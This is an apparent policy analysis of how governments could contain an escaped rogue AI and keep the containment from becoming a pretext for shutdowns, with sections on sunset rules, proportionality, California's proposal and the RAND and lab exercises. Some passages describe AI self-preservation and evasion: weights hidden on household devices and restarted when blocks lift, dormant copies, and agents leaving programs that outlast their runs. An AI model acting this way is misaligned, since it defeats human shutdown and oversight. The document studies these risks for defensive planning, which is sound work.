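A second source of evidence is the slowest of these safeguards, though officials can start the second test when the first flag appears, while a reversible measure is in force. Requiring both tests to flag an incident also means missing more real ones. In the invented example, one test misses 5% of real incidents and the pair misses almost 10%, or about one every five years instead of every ten. These missed incidents are another reason to require two tests only for the more damaging measures.

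A promise to compensate for mistakes doesn't slow the response if legislators have already set aside the money and written the rules. It might even speed the response by reassuring a cloud provider's lawyers. But if a finance ministry has to approve each payment before officials can act, the promise adds another delay.

The national estimates are too far apart to set a rate for individual businesses. A government could instead pay each business its average revenue on the same weekday over the previous few weeks, as the Rajasthan researchers compared one Sunday with earlier ones. Small firms would need quick payment without a lawsuit, and some would be overpaid. Hospitals and patients would need a separate procedure, because sales records don't measure their losses.

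Requiring a government to pay for its wrong matches, as suggested earlier, could also make its officials too cautious when the evidence is strong. A reasonable compromise would be for all the signatory states to contribute to a common fund that covers most of the cost, with that government paying the rest.

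## Preventing use as a pretext for shutdowns and censorship

A government might also invoke a playbook while knowing that no rogue AI is running. An escaped AI would be a convenient excuse for officials who want to disconnect people to silence a protest or hide a disputed vote count. The claim would be hard to check because reporters can't see a model file on a rented server the way they can see a flood. Only the government, a laboratory and a few companies would hold the evidence, and officials could refuse to release it, saying it might help the AI. By the time anyone disproved the claim, the election could be over. An honest government might behave in much the same way, acting at night and explaining little.

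### How often governments disconnect people

The digital rights group Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition, which has more than 366 member organizations, have counted internet shutdowns since 2016. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) documented at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, the count that Vodafone cited. That was the highest total so far, up from 304 in 2024.

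The count includes complete blackouts, deliberate slowing of connections, and blocks on single platforms such as Facebook. Platform blocks reached a record 94 in 2025. But the count treats a whole exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns include 36 nationwide internet cuts and another 16 in the Kurdistan region only.

| Occasion | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
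| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 | Myanmar's army cut phones and internet in Tamu township during air strikes on nearby towns |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | Togo slowed the internet from 9 am to midnight every day for two months |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Tanzania cut off the whole country for five days |
| Exams | 11 | 6 | Syria cut the internet nationwide |

Six of the election shutdowns are also counted in the protest row. Outside India, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. Those that did usually cited national security or public safety, although most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, has similarly warned that governments increasingly cut access during protests, elections and crises (UN Geneva, 2026).

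Cameroon shows how hard it can be to disprove an official explanation. On 23 October 2025, during vote counting and widespread protests, part of the country's internet failed for 17 hours. The telecoms companies CamTel and MTN blamed a fault where a submarine cable comes ashore. Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering because service returned fairly quickly, both in Cameroon and in the Central African Republic, which gets its internet through Cameroon. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because although repairing a cable on the seabed usually takes days or weeks, engineers can fix equipment on land in hours. Outsiders would have more trouble checking a government's claim that a rogue AI is hidden in its networks than a claim about a cable whose location is known.

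Thailand's case is closer to a containment order, because the threat was real. Thai authorities twice cut internet, phone and electricity service to people on the Myanmar side of the border to stop online scams run from there. The criminals switched to satellite internet and generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a markup. Thailand also ordered companies to stop supplying internet service to Cambodia, again citing cybercrime, when border tensions were high. Outsiders could not easily tell how much of that order was about crime. A rogue AI on a rival's territory would create the same mix of motives.

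### What the law already allows

Governments have considerable legal latitude to disconnect people, but they also have some legal obligations that a playbook could build on. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the covenant, interprets "necessary" to mean that a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive measure that would work.

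Suspending forty fraudulent accounts would probably pass that test, but cutting off a country because one copy might be running there almost certainly would not. A state can suspend its obligations under Article 19 in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but it must officially proclaim the emergency and tell the other parties which obligations it is suspending and why. However, China signed the covenant but never ratified it, and Myanmar, where Access Now recorded the most shutdowns in 2025, never joined.

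Telecommunications law is much more permissive. The constitution of the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, is a treaty that recognizes the public's right to use international services but gives states two broad exceptions. Article 34 lets a state cut off private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous" to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Article 35 lets a state suspend international service altogether, including traffic in transit, if it immediately notifies every other member state through the ITU's secretary-general.

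A government that suspected a rogue AI could use either article today. The "may appear dangerous" standard is lower than most of the evidence thresholds proposed for a playbook, and Article 35 requires governments to give notice but not reasons. Under Article 36, states accept no responsibility to users for damages, so the compensation fund suggested for false alarms would need its own legal basis. Article 40 is more helpful because it gives absolute priority to communications concerning safety of life. Drafters could cite it to justify keeping emergency call centers on the list of addresses that carriers may not block.

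In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or take control of them. For wire networks, the president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war, but for radio, a proclaimed national emergency or "state of public peril" is enough. Congress wrote these provisions before the internet existed, and how far they apply to it remains unsettled. A president responding to a rogue AI could probably use them more easily on mobile networks, which use radio, than on cables.

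That uncertainty contributed to a dispute in 2010. Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure to take protective measures. Opponents called the bill an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the president a blunter power, which their bill would narrow. Lieberman weakened this defense by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

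In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off internet access for nearly the whole country during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The following month, U.S. senators introduced a revised version of their cybersecurity bill that expressly denied the U.S. president any authority to shut down the internet. It would also have let companies go to court if the government classed their systems as critical infrastructure. Congress never enacted either version. A playbook could borrow the express denial, but it would need more precise wording, since a government could cut off one province and claim that it had not shut down the internet.

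### Rival companies, foreign models and private letters

A government could also use emergency powers against a particular company. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models shows why outsiders might suspect this even on thin evidence. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when the order came.

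Other facts suggest that officials were genuinely worried. LBC noted that the dispute had begun to ease across parts of the government. Washington also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, and lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that CNN identified Amazon as the partner that gave the warning about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models, so it could both lose and gain from restrictions on Anthropic.

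Outsiders could not settle the question because the order came in a private letter, Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter lacked specifics. When the order ended, neither side described the technical changes that had satisfied officials. Anthropic did not object to such powers in principle, and two days before the order it had called for the government to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

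Critics quoted by NDTV Profit argued that the order also gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. A government could instead use a playbook against a foreign competitor by removing its model from the domestic market. Open-weight models would be easy targets, because thousands of people legitimately run copies of them on rented machines, and officials could claim that the models copied themselves. Washington could describe the spread of a Chinese model as an escape, and Beijing could do the same with an American one. For publicly released models, a playbook should therefore require evidence that the copies started themselves, such as accounts opened with stolen cards, because a matching file alone would not prove this.

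Officials may be able to restrict an AI model without issuing an order. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI agreed to a government request to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to "a small group of trusted partners", but warned against making such oversight permanent. A company that depends on government contracts or licenses may find a request hard to refuse, and a court has no order to review. A playbook could require officials to put every instruction in writing and cite the clause that permits it. It could also guarantee a company's right to disclose that it has received an instruction, even when the technical details must temporarily stay secret.

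### Whether safeguards would stop a dishonest government

The most useful safeguard may be to limit the playbook to named machines and accounts. Permission to disconnect forty cloud accounts wouldn't help a government cut off a capital's internet access, and carriers and foreign governments could see immediately that a citywide shutdown fell outside the playbook.

This limit would not prevent all censorship, because a government can often silence a newspaper or a messaging service by listing just a few servers. It would also exclude national segmentation, which officials might need if a rogue AI had spread to household devices. Drafters could leave such broad measures to each country's ordinary emergency law, with no advance international approval. This would slow the response to the worst cases, but a dishonest government would not have international endorsement for the measure it would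 most like to abuse.

A ban on controlling content would deal with part of the short-list problem. Officials could stop a machine from running a model but could not order anyone to remove posts, block a news site or ban an app. A dishonest government would claim that the AI's copies were using the app to exchange commands, and this could be true, since criminals have run botnets through ordinary messaging services. In that case, the playbook should direct officials to ask the service to close the accounts involved. It should also protect tools that hide a user's location. In December 2025 the authorities in Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorized use of such tools for two months, and police penalized about 800 people and searched phones for forbidden apps, according to The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026). A government could easily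 cite a hunt for a rogue AI's hidden traffic as the reason for a similar ban.

AI models need the same protection, because many people now use chatbots to find information. As Anadolu Agency explained, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a developer to disable individual capabilities, block suspicious accounts or restrict users' access. An administration that disliked a chatbot's answers about an election might call them evidence of an unintended goal, which is one of the bill's triggers. The bill requires orders to be proportionate, but it would be safer if it also said that no order may be based on the opinions or information a model gives its users.

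A body outside the government, such as a safety institute in another country, would test the government's claim to have found copies of a rogue AI. The body would be chosen in advance so that the government could not pick a friendly one. It would receive an image of an affected machine and check whether the copy on it matched the rogue AI. A government could still deceive it by planting the copies, since a match does not show who put them there.

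Even so, other states would learn something if a government missed a deadline for submitting evidence. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that its claim is a pretext. Suppose also that honest governments submit evidence on time in 90% of cases and dishonest ones in 20%. If the deadline passes without evidence, the chance of a pretext rises to 67%. If evidence arrives on time, it falls to about 5%. These percentages are invented, but the result holds whenever honest governments are much more likely than dishonest ones to meet the deadline. Foreign carriers and cloud providers could then stop assisting a government that had missed it.

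A publication rule would require the government to release the shutdown order, its legal basis and a summary of the evidence within days. Indian law already requires officials to publish shutdown orders, yet Access Now recorded 65 shutdowns there in 2025 and 920 since 2016, almost 44% of the world total. Publication may make Indian shutdowns easier to count than those elsewhere, and the 2025 figure was India's lowest since 2017, but the rule has not ended the practice.

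Publicity can work where people can react. In September 2025, Nepal banned 26 social media platforms that had not met new registration requirements. Protests followed, and the government lifted the ban after four days. The prime minister resigned soon afterward, but more than 75 people reportedly died. A notice published only on a website would not reach people without internet access, so it would also have to go out by radio and to foreign governments. The Article 35 duty to notify other states is a model for informing foreign governments.

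People with access to a court can challenge a published order. In May 2025 the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled that Senegal's shutdowns were unlawful, nearly two years after they took place. A ruling that late may deter the next government, but it could not have helped anyone during a blackout as short as Tanzania's, which lasted five days. Courts can do more about long shutdowns, of which there are many. Rosson and Anthonio found that 75 shutdowns in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026, and they warned in their October post *Deliberately forgotten* (2026) that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year. Automatic expiry would help because governments would have to justify each extension.

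A playbook would need to let organizations outside the affected area sue, because people whose connections are shut off may be unable to reach a lawyer. Judges would also need the outside body's findings, or they would probably defer to the government on national security. In a country whose courts obey the government, neither measure would help, and other states would have to provide a remedy.

### What a playbook would add to existing abuse

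A dishonest government that controls the carriers and the courts could evade all these safeguards inside its own borders. Supporters of a playbook can reply that such a government doesn't need a playbook to justify a shutdown. Governments have shut down networks over exams and blocked platforms for failing to register, and Syria confiscated satellite equipment partly because it threatened a ministry's revenue. The ITU's constitution already lets states suspend service without giving a reason. Removing one more excuse would probably prevent few shutdowns.

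This reply is strong for purely domestic shutdowns but overlooks how an international playbook might make shutdowns harder to condemn. Critics can currently condemn a blackout without first disproving an international emergency. After Tanzania's blackout, election observers publicly condemned an election shutdown for the first time, according to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also spoke out. They might have hesitated if the government had cited a procedure that their own countries had signed. A carrier that installs fast blocking tools for containment also makes the next political shutdown easier, whatever the legal rules.

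Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the proposed American shutdown power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways or create different problems". He was discussing orders to AI companies, and his example was firms settling for a minimum safety standard, not censorship. His doubt matters more for an international playbook because its orders would cross borders.

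The greatest new danger is that states would carry out one another's orders. A government that wants to silence exiles whose website runs on servers in Ireland currently has to persuade an Irish court or company. Under a playbook that automatically recognizes foreign orders, it could send a fingerprint and a list of accounts and have the accounts suspended within an hour. Governments have already abused Interpol by requesting notices against dissidents abroad.

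The duty officer who receives a foreign order should therefore check not only the signature and the match but also that the file is not ordinary software, such as a web server. This check would take only minutes. If a government repeatedly sent false orders, the other states could stop acting on its requests but keep exchanging warnings with it, since a real rogue AI might still appear on its territory.

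## Ending the measures and reviewing them

Lawyers who draft emergency powers usually make them short-lived, because officials seldom give up a power voluntarily. The power lapses on a fixed date unless officials make the case for it again. The 72-hour limit in the Irish example is a sunset clause of this kind.

Gruetzemacher would instead keep escalatory measures until officials have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them sooner "essentially resets the clock". In his example, a rogue AI splits its weights into pieces, hides them on household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When governments start relaxing their blocks, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. If a government published an end date for its measures, such a program could use that date to time the restart.

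The two rules conflict mainly when the system is adversarial. After an accident, engineers can often disable whatever linked the systems and restart them in a "safe mode" to check them before resuming normal service.

Complete removal is a hard condition to meet because no search can prove it. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a copy survives in a cloud region, and that a search would find a surviving copy three times out of four. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. A second clean search lowers it to 1.5% and a third to 0.4%, but it never reaches zero. Gruetzemacher says the only sure methods are to leave some measures in place indefinitely or to replace the equipment. He thinks it unlikely that anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to existential.

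His paper also suggests a compromise in which recovery begins once a system is contained, although it would be harder than after complete removal. He adds that officials could swap measures, for example by disconnecting networks before they restore power, so that hospitals get their electricity back while the AI stays contained. A sunset clause can work the same way if each measure has its own end date, so that a broad measure lapses on time while a narrower one continues.

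### A 72-hour limit, hour by hour

Suppose copies in the Irish case also turn up on machines outside the forty accounts, and nobody knows how many more there are. At midnight on Saturday, carriers block sixty addresses that the copies use, and the regulator's duty officer cuts traffic into and out of the cloud region. Both orders lapse after 72 hours unless a reviewer renews them.

The reviewer should ask what another 72 hours would achieve. Let q be the probability that a copy remains, s the chance that another search would find it, L the loss it would cause after reopening, and C the cost of keeping the region closed for another period. Renewal is worthwhile when

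q × s × L > C.

The next table uses the search figures above and invented losses. Closing the region for 72 hours costs $0.1 billion. A surviving copy would cost $10 billion if the whole region reopened at once. If the region reopened in stages while engineers watched for the known file, they would catch the copy early and the loss would be $1 billion.

| Clean searches so far | Chance a copy remains | Value of another search, reopening all at once | Value of another search, reopening in stages |
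|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $1.5 billion | $0.15 billion |
| 1 | 5.9% | $0.44 billion | $0.04 billion |
| 2 | 1.5% | $0.12 billion | $0.01 billion |
| 3 | 0.4% | $0.03 billion | $0.003 billion |

If the provider plans to reopen everything at once, the region should stay closed until the third clean search, which takes nine days if each search lasts a full period. If it reopens in stages, one clean search is enough. Reopening in stages can therefore replace some of the certainty that Gruetzemacher asks for.

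If nobody is searching for copies of the AI, renewing the measures only postpones the same decision, so officials who ask for more time should have to submit a search plan. Repeating a search doesn't help much if it misses the same copies each time, such as compressed ones that no longer match the fingerprint.

The whole sequence might run like this:

| Hour | Time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
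| 0 | Sunday 00:00 | Both measures begin, and the provider starts searching the region |
| 48 | Tuesday 00:00 | The provider has removed the copies it found, and a full search finds no more. It sends the results to a reviewer who did not sign the first orders. Customers send evidence of harm |
| 60 | Tuesday 12:00 | The reviewer lets the region's isolation lapse but renews the address block, because machines in Brazil are still trying to reach the listed addresses |
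| 72 | Wednesday 00:00 | A tenth of the region's machines restart in safe mode and reconnect |
| 84 | Wednesday 12:00 | Half the machines are connected |
| 96 | Thursday 00:00 | All the machines are connected |
| 144 | Saturday 00:00 | The address block lapses, since nothing has tried to reach the addresses for two days |

Each stage lasts twelve hours because, if copies double every three hours, one surviving copy would become sixteen in that time and engineers looking for the file would probably notice. The duty officer could then disconnect that part of the region again under a new order.

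A dormant copy could stay inactive until any stage ends. The least disruptive measures should therefore last longest, and the provider could keep searching for the file's fingerprint for months with little effect on its customers. Officials could also publish the date by which their authority must end without announcing which machines will reconnect first.

The playbook also has to cover what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. The region's isolation should still lapse on time, because it hurts so many customers. The address block does little harm, so it could continue for another 24 hours, but only once. If the block lapsed too, an attack on the reviewer's phone line would be enough to free the copies.

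### Proportionality as a test

Courts in many countries judge restrictions on people's rights by their proportionality. They usually ask whether a measure helps to achieve its aim, whether it is the least restrictive measure that would do so, and whether the harm it does is excessive compared with the harm it prevents.

On Tuesday at noon, the reviewer in the example can ask these questions about both measures. The address block meets all three conditions. It is suitable because the machines in Brazil are still trying to make contact. Watching the traffic without blocking it would be milder, but it would let the copies exchange commands. The block does little harm as long as the cloud provider rechecks the list daily.

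On Sunday, isolating the region passes the test because nobody knows which machines hold copies of the AI and nothing narrower would work. By Tuesday, the provider has searched the region and can disconnect individual machines if another copy appears. The isolation then fails the test because a less restrictive measure is available, even though the officer who ordered it did nothing wrong. Officials should apply the test again at every renewal, because the information they gather during the first 72 hours makes narrower measures possible.

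A playbook should state explicitly that the "least restrictive" measure is chosen only from those that would work about as well. Otherwise, officials might think they must try every mild measure first, which could be disastrous against software that copies itself. On Sunday, suspending only the forty accounts would have been milder than isolating the region, but it would have left the other copies running.

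The third question overlaps with the earlier arithmetic on costs and losses, but it also covers harms that are hard to price, such as a clinic losing its patient records for a day. A reviewer should be able to refuse a measure that passes the arithmetic if it would seriously endanger people such as the clinic's patients.

### What the law on emergencies requires

Article 4 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some of its obligations in a grave emergency, but only as far as the situation "strictly" requires. The state must notify the other parties on the day it ends the suspension. The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts wrote at a 1984 meeting in Siracusa, Sicily, give more detailed guidance on these limits. They are not a treaty, but human rights bodies often cite them.

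Several of the principles closely fit a containment playbook. National law should set out the procedure for declaring an emergency before one happens, which supports planning in advance. The legislature should review promptly and periodically whether the measures are still necessary. When the emergency ends, the state should restore rights in full, examine the lasting consequences and compensate people who suffered injustice.

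Another principle requires each measure to address an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and a state may not impose one merely out of "an apprehension of potential danger". A lawyer could argue that a dormant copy nobody has found is only a potential danger, so the block must end. Gruetzemacher could reply that a copy waiting for the block to end is an actual danger that only the block is holding back.

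The evidence can usually distinguish an actual danger from a bare possibility. Repeated attempts by machines to reach blocked addresses show an actual danger, and so does a piece of the model's weights on a household device. After any incident, a clever system might have hidden something, so that possibility alone should never be enough to renew the measures. This rule will sometimes let a real copy survive, and the main protection against that is the cheap searches that continue after reopening.

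In August 2019 the Indian government cut communications in Jammu and Kashmir when it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor there, challenged the shutdown. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on 10 January 2020, the Supreme Court held that the rules did not permit an indefinite suspension of internet services. It required suspension orders to be proportionate, and to be published so that people could challenge them. It also told the official review committees to reconsider the orders at short intervals.

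But the court only ordered the authorities to review their own orders and did not restore the connection. High-speed mobile internet did not return to the whole region until February 2021, about 18 months after the shutdown began. Later that year a parliamentary committee found that the national ministries responsible kept no records of the shutdowns that states had ordered.

In November 2020 India's government limited each internet suspension order to 15 days, but not how many orders officials could issue in a row. In 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of a period of more than 200 days by extending its orders a few days at a time. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation reported that year that 11 of the 18 states that had shut down the internet since 2020 had not published their orders.

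A 72-hour limit in a playbook could fail in the same way, so renewal should get harder each time. An official outside the chain of command could approve the first renewal of a broad measure, a court the second, and parliament any later one. No one who decides on a renewal should belong to the government that gave the order. India's review committees consist of senior civil servants, who would have to find fault with their own colleagues.

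### California's proposal

California has published one of the most developed proposals for ending a shutdown order. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required large developers to build a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), but he changed course after the summer's break-ins. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, gave state agencies until 16 November to assess whether several changes to the law would be technically feasible and effective. These included requiring a kill switch that outside organizations would keep testing, placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, and requiring companies to report a range of loss-of-control incidents.

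The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarizes an Anadolu Agency article, officials could order a model to stop if they had "compelling evidence" that it was about to cause a catastrophe or that people were in serious danger of losing control of it. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

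CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains that the state would step in only when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that the state would also step in when companies are unable to. Developers would prepare containment procedures with cloud providers, including ways to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent organizations would regularly test whether a model could resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

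This meets two of the requirements for ending an order that other proposals leave out, because it states a condition for withdrawal and makes a review compulsory. It also gives a company a faster route to a judge than Lieu's bill does.

In Anadolu's account, however, the order has no fixed end date and lasts until officials withdraw it. Officials who were slow to decide that the danger had passed could keep a model offline for months unless a court intervened. Using the same evidence standard for every measure is also a problem, because "compelling evidence" is a sensible requirement for a full shutdown but a high one for pausing a single agent.

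The withdrawal rule works best for a model on its developer's own servers. Engineers who switch it off there know where it is and only have to determine whether they have fixed the fault. An escaped copy that has gone dormant might pose no imminent danger, and officials would then have to lift the order while the copy survived. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

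California can't yet use any of this because the recommendations need legislation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents them as next steps for the state's existing AI laws. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing advanced AI, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

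### What a review should establish

An after-action review should be able to answer these questions:

1. Was a rogue AI present, and if not, what set off the alarm?
2. What did officials know when they signed each order, and did that evidence meet the playbook's threshold?
3. Did the measure stop the copies, or had they already stopped or moved elsewhere?
4. Who was harmed, by how much, and have they received compensation?
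5. Would a narrower or shorter measure have worked as well?
6. Did every measure end when it should have, including the tools that carriers installed to carry it out?

Asking the second question protects officials from hindsight. Officials who isolate a cloud region on a 20% suspicion, as the earlier figures justify, will be responding to a false alarm four times out of five. If reviewers treat every false alarm as a mistake, officials will wait too long the next time. Officials should therefore record the probability they estimate when they sign an order, so that reviewers can compare many estimates with what happened. If officials signed twenty orders at 20% each, about four should turn out to be real emergencies. If none did, the officials were almost certainly overestimating, since twenty independent false alarms would occur only about 1% of the time.

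Gruetzemacher considers a recovery inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power. Reviewers should therefore list every blocking tool that carriers installed and recommend whether to remove it.

Whoever ordered the measures should not run the review. California's plan is weak here because the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives companies' incident reports under SB 53, would be investigating its own handling of them. Air accident investigations are a better model. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashed leads the inquiry, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators issue a preliminary report within about 30 days and aim to finish within a year.

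A rogue AI incident would affect several countries at once, so the signatories should agree beforehand on how to choose which state leads the investigation. The lead state should be one that neither lost the model nor ordered the most damaging measures. In the invented case, Japan could lead, with Ireland, Canada and Brazil represented. The investigators would need the power to demand records from companies, because otherwise those who caused an incident will decide what the public learns about it. A separate court or regulator could deal with liability.

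Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, including unpatched software flaws and the signs that engineers still use to find dormant copies. SB 53 is a partial guide. According to the text on CounselStack, only staff who need to know may see companies' reports on the risks of models used internally. The bill also exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley.

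That exemption makes companies more willing to report, but it would be far too broad for a review of government action. The public should always learn what officials ordered, when each measure began and ended, which threshold they relied on and what it cost. Each redaction should have its own end date, such as the day a flaw is patched. In the meantime, a committee of legislators with security clearance could read the full review and confirm that the public version is accurate.

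### How findings should change the triggers

Reviews are of little use if the playbook stays the same. Suppose reviewers find that 40 of the 100 false flags the invented test produces each year came from one kind of software update. Excluding that pattern would cut false flags to 60 and raise the chance that a flag is right from about 2% to 3%, but a rogue AI could then avoid detection by imitating the update. Before adopting the change, the drafters should run the new trigger on records of earlier real incidents to check that it still fires. They should also keep some inexpensive monitoring of the excluded pattern.

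The signatories should be slower to change the thresholds than the technical signs, because a single incident is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. They will face pressure to act on any suspicion after a disaster and to require near certainty after an embarrassing false alarm. They could let experts change the technical signs at any time but change the thresholds only once a year, after looking at all the reviews together.

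Reviewing only the cases in which officials ordered containment would also give a distorted picture, because officials can wrongly decline to order it and a test can fail to trigger when it should. California would require an investigation after each shutdown order. No government ordered containment in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so a rule like California's would not have required a review of it. A playbook should therefore also require a review whenever a laboratory confirms that its model ran outside its control, and whenever an officer refused a request for containment and the damage later exceeded a set amount.

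## Rehearsing the playbook and testing it on the July 2026 incident

A rehearsal can expose in an afternoon some of the faults that reviewers would otherwise find only after an emergency has caused harm. No international containment playbook exists to rehearse, but RAND has run American officials and researchers through a simulated rogue AI emergency without one. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face allows another kind of test, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published enough detail to examine, date by date, what a playbook would have changed.

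### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of top officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

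The players began with an unexplained cyberattack that had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. In the next turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

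Until the players had that answer, their advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Adversary |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Necessary partner |
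| Unknown | Strengthen defenses around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate suspect data centers, plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles | None |

The players saw that they could not prepare for a clash with China while asking for its close cooperation. A military response also makes sense only against an opponent with something to lose. A government can weigh the threat to its forces and economy and decide to stop, but the players did not know what the agents wanted or whether a threat would deter them. The players asked for research into what motives a rogue AI might have and how to communicate with one.

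The players called the measures in the last row "no-regret" options because they help no matter who the attacker is. A playbook could authorize these first and hold the others until officials have established who is behind the attack. But the players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Fear of another attack is a good reason to act sooner, but it doesn't help identify the attacker.

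All four groups also doubted that the United States could switch off so many connected machines, and they did not know which to disconnect first. Lacking a better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers, so American officials would need those companies' help too.

Once they knew about the agents, all four groups wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who helped write up the exercise, published his doubts about the pulse option a month later. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, and the channel announced in September 2026 may partly meet that need. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that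 might be dangerous.

Four role-played runs are weak evidence of what officials would do. Even if only half of all such groups would ask for a back channel to China, all four would do so about 6% of the time. The groups also weren't a random sample, since RAND looked for people who knew or cared about AI policy. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. Everyone played an American official, so nobody played the Chinese government, a carrier or a cloud provider. The players also recommended actions without having to carry them out.

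The exercise's larger limitation as a test of playbooks is that it contained no false alarm. The organizers told every group that AI agents were to blame, and in the game they were. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may criticize ready-made playbooks. Those runs would test playbooks better if some groups learned in the second turn, after choosing their measures, that the cause was a criminal gang or a faulty update.

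### The laboratories' exercises and stand-down drills

AI companies are rehearsing too, but outsiders know little about it. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cites an October 2026 Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts financial services, telecommunications, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not consider these scenarios inevitable. One subject is how to inform Congress after a major incident, which might prompt legislators to try to slow or stop AI development. Planning for this is reasonable, but it is partly political, and it would not show whether a carrier could act on a company's request in the middle of the night.

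Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a narrower exercise, the stand-down drill. An organization orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach its systems. Under the proposal, agents should get no access to those systems until the organization is sure they will obey. The proposal is aimed especially at military buyers and operators of critical infrastructure.

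The check on access matters because an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. A model may acknowledge an order to stop while its harness still lets it act. The organization also has to test its agents as a team. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the nonprofit's review of the July incident with Redwood Research, supports both points. Some of OpenAI's agents had set up small automatic programs that sent information to other agents after the runs of the agents that created them had ended. A drill that only counted running agents would have missed these programs.

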